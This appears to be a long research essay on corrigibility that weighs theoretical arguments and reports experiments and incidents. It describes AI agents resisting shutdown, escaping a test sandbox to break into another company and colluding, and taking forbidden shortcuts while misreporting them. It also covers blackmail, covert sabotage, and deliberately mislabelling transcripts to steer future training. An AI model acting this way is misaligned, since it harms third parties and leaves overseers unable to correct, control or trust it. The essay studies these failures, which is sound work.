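Anthropic's constitution for Claude is the best-known alternative to making corrigibility an AI's only goal. In it, Anthropic describes values it hopes Claude will hold as its own, such as honesty and care for others, and asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. Anthropic intends this priority to hold even when Claude's other values seem to conflict with it.

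Anthropic's constitution for Claude considers training an AI to care only about following some outside source of direction. It grants that such an AI would be less likely to resist oversight because of its own values, but gives two main reasons against the approach. If the AI ever stopped deferring, it would have no other ethical grounding, and training for obedience and indifference might affect its character in other, unwanted ways. Anthropic therefore wants Claude both to have values of its own and to accept human oversight. If Claude's values turn out badly, people can still correct it, and if it rejects oversight, its values should still lead it to treat people decently. The constitution acknowledges that this middle course is messier than either extreme and has some of the risks of each.

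Harms thinks that training an AI to be both ethical and corrigible undermines the main advantage of corrigibility. The AI will learn only an approximation of ethics, and may defend that approximation as the paperclip AI defends its goal of making paperclips. It might then deceive its developers for reasons it believes are ethical.

McCluskey gives the example of an AI trained not to depict violence. Someone might later want it to show accurately how a company mistreats animals, but an AI that had come to value the rule for its own sake could resist the change. McCluskey suspects that as AI systems get better at long-term planning, a rule like this could become a goal of preventing depictions of violence everywhere and permanently. A limit on the AI's own actions would then have become a consequentialist goal, and such goals usually give an AI a reason to avoid correction. McCluskey presents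 this as an intuition that needs more rigorous analysis.

Some evidence suggests that trained values can interfere with instructions. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, some models did worse work for harmful causes without saying so. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, simeon_c (2026) blames safety training for an incident in which AI agents acted against a legitimate user's wishes, arguing that making models resist every attempt at misuse leaves them paranoid about anything remotely similar. This is one participant's diagnosis, and the post includes no experiment to test it. Neither example shows a model resisting correction to protect its values, which is what Harms and McCluskey fear.

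Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, argues that the conflict is hard to avoid because people want AI to follow instructions, obey the law, avoid catastrophic harm and submit to retraining, and in many situations it cannot do all of these. In one of Davidson's cases, the AI must choose between submitting to retraining and preventing harm. Anthropic's constitution favours oversight in that case, but leaves Claude free to refuse to take part in the harm itself. CAST leaves the decision to the principal. Harms accepts that a purely corrigible AI told to build a bioweapon should check repeatedly that its principal understands the consequences, and then build it. The goal is simpler, but this is a serious drawback, and it makes the choice of principal, and the concentration of power in that principal's hands, much more important.

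Anthropic's approach resembles Nayebi's in ranking safety above other aims, but it relies on Claude's understanding of a written document, while Nayebi uses fixed weights. If training reliably makes Claude put oversight first, its other values can't do the damage Harms predicts, because they don't affect whether it accepts a correction. If training fails to do this, Claude might still have roughly good values, while an AI trained only for corrigibility would have whatever values remained. Harms's approach is better if an AI's other values are the most likely cause of such a failure, while Anthropic's is better if corrigibility is likely to fail for other reasons, such as an unfamiliar situation or a jailbreak.

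### When the principal dies

CAST also needs a clear account of what a corrigible agent would do. Suppose the manager dies while the dental assistant is moving Thursday's appointments, and nobody has replaced her. In the 2024 CAST posts, Harms thought a corrigible agent should quickly try to leave a note saying that it no longer had a principal, finish the order it was carrying out and shut down. If the manager had named a successor, the agent would become corrigible to that person instead.

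In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?* (November 2026), Harms reports a change of mind and now thinks that an agent that believes its manager has died should become passive, meaning it stops acting on the world but keeps observing and thinking. If the manager is actually alive, they can correct the agent more easily while it can still listen. Harms sees a similar choice for an agent that finds, when first switched on, that its designers left an important part of its goal unclear. Someone who recently debated that case with Harms still favours shutting down.

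The new answer handles a mistaken report better, but it leaves the agent running without a principal, with time to think. In Byrnes's story, thinking changed the AI's loyalty. The agent could decide that the manager would have wanted it to obey her daughter, or to protect the clinic from its new owners. An agent that had shut down could not do either, and people could still switch it back on if the manager turned out to be alive.

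Either policy would probably be safe enough in a dental clinic. The disagreement matters more for training, because Harms proposes to teach corrigibility largely through examples. Examples written in 2024 would have labeled shutting down as the corrigible response, while examples written now would label it as a mistake. Arbital's page on corrigibility leaves open the related question of whether an AI should help people shut it down or merely not get in their way, though Soares and colleagues preferred an agent that helps.

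A concept can be useful even if it has borderline cases. McCluskey considers corrigibility less complex than democracy or human values, and thinks that trainers who understand it well could teach it to a language model. But McCluskey also worries that people who try to describe corrigibility arrive at different concepts, many of which would probably not work. Potham and Harms replaced the word "corrigibility" in their training material with an invented term, "anapartistic", because language models associate the original word with ethical reasoning, balancing different people's interests and long-term planning. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), which awarded $14,000 to Hudson's transformation, Harms judged that no publication from the past year had been a huge leap in understanding corrigibility.

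Until the concept is clearer, an agent in an unfamiliar situation will have to work out for itself what corrigibility requires. The assistant whose manager has died, for example, can no longer ask her, so it must rely on its own judgement while nobody has the authority to correct it.

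## Whether capable systems can stay weakly goal-directed

An assistant that has lost its manager will probably do less harm if its goals are weak. With no aim beyond its current task, it would finish or stop, and then wait. Pessimists doubt that a highly capable AI would stay like that, for four separate reasons. They argue that agents with inconsistent preferences do worse than consistent ones, that skill at hard tasks works against accepting correction, that developers and customers prefer agents with stronger goals, and that an AI that can examine itself will strengthen whatever goals it has. The first argument draws on theorems. The other three are forecasts, so experience can count against them.

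### Inconsistent preferences and sure losses

Suppose the dental assistant buys the clinic's gloves from one of three suppliers. It prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, and it will pay $10 to switch to a supplier it prefers. It starts with A.

| Step | Moves from | Moves to | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $10 |
| 2 | C | B | $20 |
| 3 | B | A | $30 |

The assistant has A again but has lost $30, and it would willingly repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) also requires that the victim know in advance what choices it will face, so that ignorance cannot explain the loss.

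The coherence argument builds on cases like this. A very capable agent would not lose money needlessly, so its preferences must be consistent. An agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility, and a maximiser resists shutdown for the same reason as Russell's coffee robot.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The version of the dental assistant that only follows rules, such as never calling before nine, maximises a function that equals 1 whenever it does what its rules prescribe, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a similar function. So does the glove buyer, if its utility depends on the whole history of its trades and is higher when it trades in circles. Knowing only that an agent maximises expected utility is therefore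 not enough to predict that it will resist shutdown, or do anything else in particular.

A researcher who had used Shah's construction before pointed out that it needs one refinement. Suppose the assistant could run for 100 steps, but the manager will shut it down after 10. If it scores 1 for each step on which it follows its rules, it gets 10 by obeying them until shutdown. Disabling the shutdown button on the first step breaks a rule and scores 0, but the assistant can then score 99 over the remaining steps. To avoid this, every step after the first breach must also score 0. The problem does not arise in Shah's version because he assumed a run that never ends. But a developer who rewards an agent for each rule it follows could easily end up with one that breaks a rule now so that it can follow more of them later.

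*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but objects that a system will look goal-directed if treating it as a utility maximiser is a useful way to predict it. Shah's score for the rule-follower doesn't help predict what the assistant will do, because one has to know that before writing the score down. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues that coherence still pushes agents towards goals. Shah agrees that this argument works for an agent that cares about fairly simple things, but replies that it assumes goal-directedness from the start.

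Training might justify that assumption. A commenter who returned to Shah's argument in 2026 points out that reinforcement learning rewards an AI for outcomes. Agents that run in circles get less reward, so training would remove a preference for doing so. This seems right for systems that developers train on outcomes, but it is a claim about training methods, and no theorem establishes it. Developers who rewarded each action by an overseer's forecast, as MONA does, would instead select for actions that the overseer expects to turn out well.

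### Gaps that cost nothing

Thornley attacks the coherence argument at a different point, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The theorem that people usually have in mind, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, it prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
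- Transitivity: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided that it gets the same thing otherwise.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The theorem itself is not about losing money, so showing that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid sure losses requires a money pump against every agent that violates any of the four axioms.

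In reply, Shah offered a small theorem that does start from money pumps. Write P(x, y) for the amount an agent would pay to swap x for y, with a negative amount if it would have to be paid. If nobody can pump the agent, then

P(A, C) > 0 and P(C, B) > 0 imply P(B, A) < 0

Otherwise the agent would lose money by trading from A back to A, as in the glove example. Thornley accepts the proof, but it rules out only cycles. The proof also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every swap.

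Completeness matters here because the POST agent violates it by design. Suppose the POST version of the dental assistant can either keep a run that ends tonight with 10 appointments or trade it for a choice between a run that ends tomorrow night with 30 appointments and one that ends tonight with 9. It has no preference between runs of different lengths, so it might make the trade and then pick the run with 9. That would be a sure loss, because it prefers 10 appointments tonight to 9.

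Thornley's remedy is for the assistant never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After turning down the 10, it rules out the 9 and takes the longer run. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between the longer run and the 9.

Thornley also proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows what choices are coming and can look ahead. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy could make it act against its preferences only by ruling out B, as worse than A, and leaving C, which it likes even less than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned A down.

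The policy does require a good memory. An agent like Yue's, whose software compressed the earlier part of its work, could forget that it had turned down 10 appointments and settle for 9. The assumption about transitivity is also open to dispute. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible decision theory for agents with gaps in their preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys the principle that an agent should not disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. If that is right, Thornley's agent must violate either this principle or the proof's assumption about transitivity.

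The mathematics on both sides is sound, but the theorems behind the coherence argument, like Hudson's theorem about interruption, describe agents that already have preferences of a certain kind. They do not show that capable systems will have such preferences. If a capable agent kept gaps in its preferences for a long time and lost nothing by it, that would be evidence against the prediction that such gaps must close. Models' consistent rankings of outcomes are weak evidence for the prediction, because those rankings did not make models work any harder in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment.

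### Skill at reaching hard outcomes

Yudkowsky argues that as an agent becomes more competent, it learns habits that conflict with corrigibility. This argument does not depend on the agent having consistent preferences. To stay corrigible, an assistant whose whole training has taught it not to let things stop it would have to keep making an exception for its manager's orders.

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

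Yudkowsky has compared a capable agent that accepts correction to one that understands arithmetic but believes that 2 + 2 = 5, which conflicts with everything else it knows about numbers. Shah finds the comparison unconvincing, because logic requires an AI's beliefs to be consistent but does not require it to have any particular goal. An AI can therefore know exactly how to prevent a shutdown without doing so.

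Shah also made a more positive case in an exchange with Byrnes, who thought that training was very unlikely to produce corrigibility by chance. Shah asked why the same reasoning did not show that training was unlikely to produce powerful AI. The obvious answer is that training selects for power because power helps an AI achieve goals. But accepting correction helps an AI serve a user, so training an AI to be really helpful might select for that too. On this view, a dental assistant that ignored the manager would be worse at its job, and doing the job well would include noticing when she had changed her mind.

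Byrnes replied that developers can easily write a training objective that rewards power, such as earning as much money as possible, but that he could not think of one that only a corrigible agent would satisfy. A deceptive agent could take the same actions for different reasons and get the same score. The objective would have to depend on motives inside the model, and Byrnes didn't know how to write one like that. His argument is better than Shah's, at least for agents capable enough to know when they are in training. Shah's point still has some force for weaker systems, because an agent that cannot plan a deception has to learn to be helpful in some simpler way.

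An incident in July 2026 provides evidence for both sides. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. Yudkowsky would expect this of an agent trained to get past obstacles. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later test of how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around it. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software, even though the instructions did not make the model less skilled. So skill alone does not determine whether a model respects limits. But an agent that respects limits because of its instructions may stop doing so if it loses those instructions, as Yue's agent lost its approval rule.

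### Subgoals and their limits

John Wentworth and David Lorell give a different reason to think that a capable AI can also accept correction. A good planner breaks a large goal into subgoals and limits how it pursues each one. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips may build a factory, but not in a way that ruins its other preparations.

Checking every step against the final goal soon takes the planner a lot of computation when many subplans run at once, since ten subplans with ten options each give ten billion combinations. It takes much less computation to restrict each subplan to actions that are local, easy to undo and unlikely to interfere with the others. Wentworth and Lorell hope that these restrictions are similar whatever the final goal is. If so, developers might be able to build an AI that treats everything it does as a subgoal and has no final goal. Such an assistant would fill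 the appointment book without tying up the phones or deleting records that somebody might need, and would leave the manager free to change her plans.

If they are right, a competent system would be close to corrigible, because planning well includes respecting the limits. One reader compared the limits to property rights in an internal market, where each subplan is charged for the floor space and machine time it uses and the noise it makes. Another thought that some effects would be too hard to price. People react in complicated ways to what an AI does, so the AI would often do better to be cautious than to calculate the damage to its reputation.

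The second reader's main worry was that strict limits tend to be either brittle or too restrictive. Nearly everything an agent does is irreversible in some small way, so a firm rule against irreversible actions would paralyse it, and a looser rule would leave loopholes. A corrigible agent can avoid this problem by asking its principal, but an agent that only respects the limits of subgoals need not have a principal. This is a serious gap, because the assistant would keep out of the way of other people's plans but would have no particular reason to obey the manager rather than the hygienist, or a patient who wanted it to stop. The reader still thought the idea could be a good source of examples for training an agent to be corrigible.

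Neither Yudkowsky nor Wentworth and Lorell have proved their claims. It would count against Yudkowsky's forecast if agents got much better at long tasks and still accepted new kinds of interruption as readily as before, and it would support his forecast if every gain in skill undid some of the training to accept correction. The useful test of Wentworth and Lorell's view would be whether agents trained on very different tasks learn the same limits without anyone teaching them those limits.

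### Tools, services and agents

Even if developers can build capable systems with weak goals, they may not want to. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argued that tool AIs, which only give people information and leave all the actions to them, would be less efficient and less valuable than agents that act for themselves. If the dental assistant only drafted messages, and the manager took half a minute to approve each of 200 a day, she would spend an hour and forty minutes a day on approvals. A clinic whose assistant sent its own messages would save that time. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because agents can learn how to learn.

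Some tool AIs may produce plans that would turn them into agents. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool AI that has to find the best plan for achieving some goal with its owner's resources. The AI is itself one of those resources, and probably the most capable, so the best plan is likely to put the AI in charge of carrying it out.

Shah offered Google Maps as an example of a system that plans well and never seeks power. A critic answered that Google Maps uses a model of the world that people gave it, while a generally intelligent system has to build its own. The critic also doubted that having a person carry out the plan makes much difference, because a person who can't understand the plan is only following the AI's instructions, and one who can might as well check it and let the AI do the work. Checking is still useful because it gives the person a chance to refuse, but the critic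 is right that it protects them only as long as they understand what they are approving.

Eric Drexler proposed a middle course, in which AI consists of many separate services, each with a bounded task. A service can act, so it is more useful than a tool that only gives advice, but it has no goals for what happens after its task is done. Drexler does not dismiss the danger from agents, and describes the importance of concerns about them as "assumed, not debated" in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*. That post adds that if people knew how to build safe general AI, they could probably use the same methods to build unsafe agents. The possibility that somebody will turn services into agents is therefore a problem for every approach to safety, not just Drexler's.

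Gwern was right on the commercial question. Companies now sell agents and use them to do much of their own engineering. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to verify.

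But an agent can act for a long time without strong goals in every sense. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to seem to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. By early 2026, selection had produced agents that optimised hard within a task but showed much less sign of goals that outlast it.

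The July incident fits that pattern. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a rather narrow goal, as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced it. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

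Nobody at OpenAI set out to train an agent that would break into another company, but the training rewarded results, and persistence got results. OpenAI is now expanding training that also grades how a model did a task and rewards it for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. This is the best reply to the selection argument, because developers choose much of what they select for, and customers also have reasons to avoid an agent that will not stop. Unfortunately, the pressure toward persistence is steadier than the pressure against it, because persistence helps in almost every training run, while the harm from too much of it shows up only now and then, and sometimes only after weeks.

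Gwern's forecast was about agents, and events have largely confirmed it. The further forecast, that competition will favour goals that outlast the task, is still open. It would look less likely if services with firm limits kept their customers as projects grew from weeks to months, and more likely if companies quietly dropped those limits because their rivals' agents finished more work.

### An AI that examines itself

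A disposition is reflectively stable if an agent keeps it when able to examine and change itself. Weak goals may not be reflectively stable, even if training instils them perfectly.

The reason is an asymmetry between goals and rules. Suppose the dental assistant may edit its own instructions, and that it has a rule against calling before nine and a mild wish for a full appointment book. The wish gives it a reason to delete the rule, since earlier calls would fill more slots, but the rule is only about phone calls, so it gives the assistant no reason to delete the wish. One commenter on Shah's argument concluded that if an AI is partly goal-directed, that part will tend to remove the rest. Shah thought this seemed right, though proving it would take further assumptions about the rest of the AI.

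Developers could add a rule against editing the rules without approval. Deleting either rule would then be forbidden, and an assistant that cared about its own actions would leave both alone. But developers can't easily block every workaround. The assistant might keep both rules and ask a colleague's AI to make the early calls. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the closest thing to the forbidden action that the rules still allow. An assistant with a stronger wish will look harder for such a strategy.

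An AI with gaps in its preferences might also fill them in when it reflects, to protect itself from money pumps. Thornley doubts this. If the agent knows that an option is available, its policy already keeps it from choosing anything worse. If it doesn't know, its loss comes from ignorance, which changing its preferences would not fix. Someone else might choose complete preferences for a short-sighted agent, to spare it losses it could not foresee. But an AI's developers choose its preferences, and they can decide to leave the gaps in.

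Reflection can also change an AI without any goal driving the change, as in Byrnes's story of the AI that came to care about its supervisor's friend. To prevent this, Byrnes suggests, among other things, storing an early version of the AI, waking it from time to time, showing it what the current version is doing, and letting it undo any changes it thinks harmful. This might work for gradual drift if the early version can still understand what its successor is doing. Such drift gives less reason for pessimism than the asymmetry does, since random changes could weaken a goal as easily as strengthen it.

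### Limited systems joined together

A set of systems with weak goals may act like a single system with a stronger goal. The clinic could have one AI for reminders, one for billing and one for the waiting list, each pursuing only its own task. If they can leave notes for one another, the billing AI may ask for access to patients' records, the reminder AI may pass on its password, and the waiting-list AI may use both. Each step is a reasonable response to the last, but the group ends up with access that the manager never gave to any of them.

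Something similar happened in July with agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately. They found a way to exchange messages, shared what they discovered and divided up the work. Some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and information that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of subgoal, and it appeared in agents whose assigned task was to pass a test. OpenAI believes the communication began as a side effect of training other agents to work in teams.

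The group was not very coherent. Agents got in each other's way, some refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing, and the extra effort did not improve their scores. But the incident counts against Drexler's proposal, which depends on services staying within their bounds when they work alongside each other. It also came after the period that METR assessed, so METR's finding about long-term power does not cover it. The agents kept pursuing test answers for days, which falls well short of a plan to gain lasting power. Drexler's proposal would look stronger if large teams of agents worked together for months and each still refused instructions that came only from its peers. OpenAI is building training environments to teach its models to refuse such instructions.

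### Good behaviour on the inputs that matter

Yudkowsky and Soares expect current training methods to give AIs a mix of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards. They think these drives would lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems, or in situations unlike those of training. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (November 2025) that the drives may be strange, but that an AI that follows instructions mainly needs to reject opportunities to go rogue. In his view, its reasons for rejecting them can be strange too, as long as it behaves safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets.

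Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for much practical use even though they misclassify specially altered pictures that would fool no human. This standard of reliability is lower than reflective stability in every possible situation, and developers can at least partly test for it.

The lower standard helps less when there are more dangerous inputs. If the dental assistant gets 100 chances to do serious harm and has an independent 99.9% probability of refusing each one, there is about a 10% chance of at least one slip. With 10,000 chances, it would slip about ten times. The July agents also show that the number of chances is not fixed in advance. An agent that searches hard finds dangerous options its developers did not know existed, and messages from other agents can present it with more. Carlsmith's reply is therefore much more convincing for an agent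 that optimises gently and works alone.

Carlsmith concedes that an AI with some long-term goals might look for the nearest unblocked strategy, or behave well only while it believes people are testing it. Strange drives also make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people work out how to make the next generation safe, but thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to restrain AIs smarter than people.

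So the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is partly about timing. If agents with lasting memories kept to their limits through months of work, including work on their own instructions, the case that reflection strengthens goals would be much weaker. Carlsmith's hope would be less plausible if agents kept finding harmful options faster than developers could train them to reject them.

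## What language models do when a task conflicts with a correction

A language model working as an agent gets most of its goals from the task in its prompt. Experiments on such models therefore test whether a system without strong long-term goals will accept correction. Researchers give a model a task, then either order it to stop or forbid the easiest way to finish, and count how often it disobeys. The rate has ranged from zero to well over 90%, depending on the model, the task and the wording of the order.

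### Maths problems and a shutdown script

In the best-known experiment, first published in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, the model received a message that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad recounts that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

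An instruction to comply with shutdown cut shutdown resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Developers usually put their firmest rules in the system prompt, a standing text that takes priority over anything the user types. But *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of stop commands, reports that most models became more likely to resist when the researchers put the instruction there.

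A model might resist shutdown because it values its own survival, or because it thinks its job is to finish the problems whatever happens. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, favours the second explanation. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same set-up and found that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. It stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown came first.

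Thorstad adds that, in that investigation, three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the prompt explained that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. They also stopped when the prompt explained that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them. A model that valued its survival should have resisted harder on learning that it would be replaced.

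But the coffee argument never depended on a wish to survive, and these models apparently bypassed the script only because they had problems to solve. Once the instructions included an order to comply with shutdown, they were also not very ambiguous, and an agent that did what its principal meant should have understood them. The clarifications show that the motive came from the task and that a sentence in the prompt could override it. That is much easier to fix than a drive for self-preservation, provided somebody anticipates the need for that sentence.

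Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task, that nothing harmful depended on the shutdown, and that after the first instruction the problem was largely limited to Grok 4. These are good reasons not to predict catastrophe from the result, but they matter less for everyday correction.

### Shortcuts that break the rules

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) tried to separate models' tendency to pursue a task from confusion about instructions. It gave ten models seven realistic computing jobs, each with an approved way to finish and a shortcut. In one job, the agent had to submit some analyses before its virtual machine was decommissioned. It could request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, the agent's team was short of cloud-computing credits, and the agent could take some from another team without the finance department's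 approval.

Each job came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them (5.1%). The differences that the study reports between versions imply these counts:

| Version of the job | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
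| The same, with critical stakes described as existential | 3 |
| Rule against the shortcut left vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

When the rule was clear and the approved route worked, models took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs (2%). Blocking the approved route raised the rate to nearly 18%, while raising the stakes had no effect. Models almost never took a permitted shortcut that did not help with the job. This is roughly what the coffee argument predicts for an agent that cares about its present task, because such an agent breaks a rule when the rule keeps it from finishing.

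Misunderstanding explains less here than it did with the maths problems. The researchers reviewed all 86 cases and found that in 83 the agent had taken a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the approved route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or other document that set the limit before it went ahead. Opening a document does not prove that a model understood it, but these agents had at least been shown the rule.

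In the credits job, the approved steps left the team 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Some agents that took shortcuts also misdescribed them. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, called one unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not conclude that it meant to deceive anyone, but a principal who read that report would have had no reason to correct the model.

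Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved route was blocked. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an official way to report that the job was stuck cut this to 4 of 18. Some of the problem may therefore come from jobs that give an agent no acceptable way to fail.

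### Stop orders in the middle of a job

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues returned to testing plain orders to stop in *ShutdownMod*. Their method, which Thornley helped to develop, cuts off a record of an agent at work partway through, inserts a shutdown request and asks a model to respond. It can turn almost any existing record into a test, so researchers don't need to invent a special scenario that models might learn to recognise.

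The study used 50 records each from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs; Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line jobs; and SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Seven models each received six kinds of request at ten points in every record, for a total of 63,000 tests. The requests ranged from a plain order to stop to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget.

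An agent should not stop for just anyone, so the researchers gave each model a tool for checking whether a request carried the trusted operator's signature. With this tool, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the real conversations.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed the signature tool. They also planted false requests in files and search results that the agent read during its work, where the right response was to carry on. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

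| Model | Ignored genuine request, signature tool available | Ignored genuine request, no tool | Stopped for false request, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

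Without the tool, models that obeyed genuine requests tended to obey false ones too. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks very corrigible in the middle column, but an outsider could have stopped it most of the time. Fable 5 seems to resist correction, but it ignored no genuine requests once it could check who had sent them. A high refusal rate may therefore reflect reasonable suspicion, and the remedy is a better channel for corrections.

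In the real conversations, 61% of the failures came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine, so suspicion does not explain all of them. In 18.5% of the failures, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, so some may have been harmless. In another 26%, the model gave priority to the task. In others, the model chose to finish because it was nearly done. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that explicitly ordered it to stop as a reason to work faster: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

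In many failures, the agent gave no explanation or refusal. Without the signature tool, agents failed 502 times on the two benchmarks, and in 385 of those cases the agent neither stopped nor asked to postpone. Typically it continued the task, as the agent in Yue's inbox did. A developer who searched only for open refusals would have missed most of the failures.

Biyani and colleagues note that their method tests only what an agent does after a request arrives. An agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. Thornley's theorem and the calculation about the appointment book both concern what happens before a request arrives, so the low rates are only weak evidence against them.

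### Conflicts that do not come from the task

In the experiments so far, the model disobeyed to finish a task someone had given it. Anthropic has also looked for cases where a model acts on a motive of its own. In its 2025 study, a model working for a fictional company learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Leading models blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs. *The Law of Stop* cautions that experiments like this show what models can do, not how often they do it in practice. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on that scenario.

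In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an AI agent at a fictional laboratory has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The project lead has overruled the agent and restricted what it can post. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it made the procedure do nothing, reported success, and admitted the change only when the project lead questioned it directly.

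Most of the other models also interfered in some runs, from 2 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.6, but they nearly always told the team. Open interference is still a failure to accept a decision, but it undermines correction far less than sabotage does, because the team knows what happened and can reverse it.

A second experiment concerns training, the main way developers correct a model. The researchers asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript the AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers also told the models that developers would use transcripts with this label to train such behaviour out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 74% of the time. When the models were told instead that developers would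 train against transcripts labelled "compliant", their error rates fell to 17% and 3%.

The transcripts and correct labels were the same in both conditions, so the models were choosing labels partly for their effect on future training. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 7%, though the model then often declined to give a label. Declining is a legitimate way to object, because the developers can see it. Some Claude models gave false labels even when they had an explicit option to decline, up to 27% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

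A model can also disobey for admirable reasons. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 discovers that the founder it works for is misleading investors. In one run, it leaked information to a lawyer and, after the founder had told it to stop taking actions, warned the investors while he was away. In other runs, it helped him hide the evidence. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should have refused, which would have kept it from either taking part in the fraud or disobeying the founder's instruction to stop.

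Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched deliberately for failures and adjusted the scenarios to the models they were testing, so their failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use and cannot be used to rank the models. The failures do show that something other than the assigned task can influence what a model does. Similarly, models in a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026) acted to protect other AI models from shutdown, which the researchers thought might reflect a general aversion to harming other agents.

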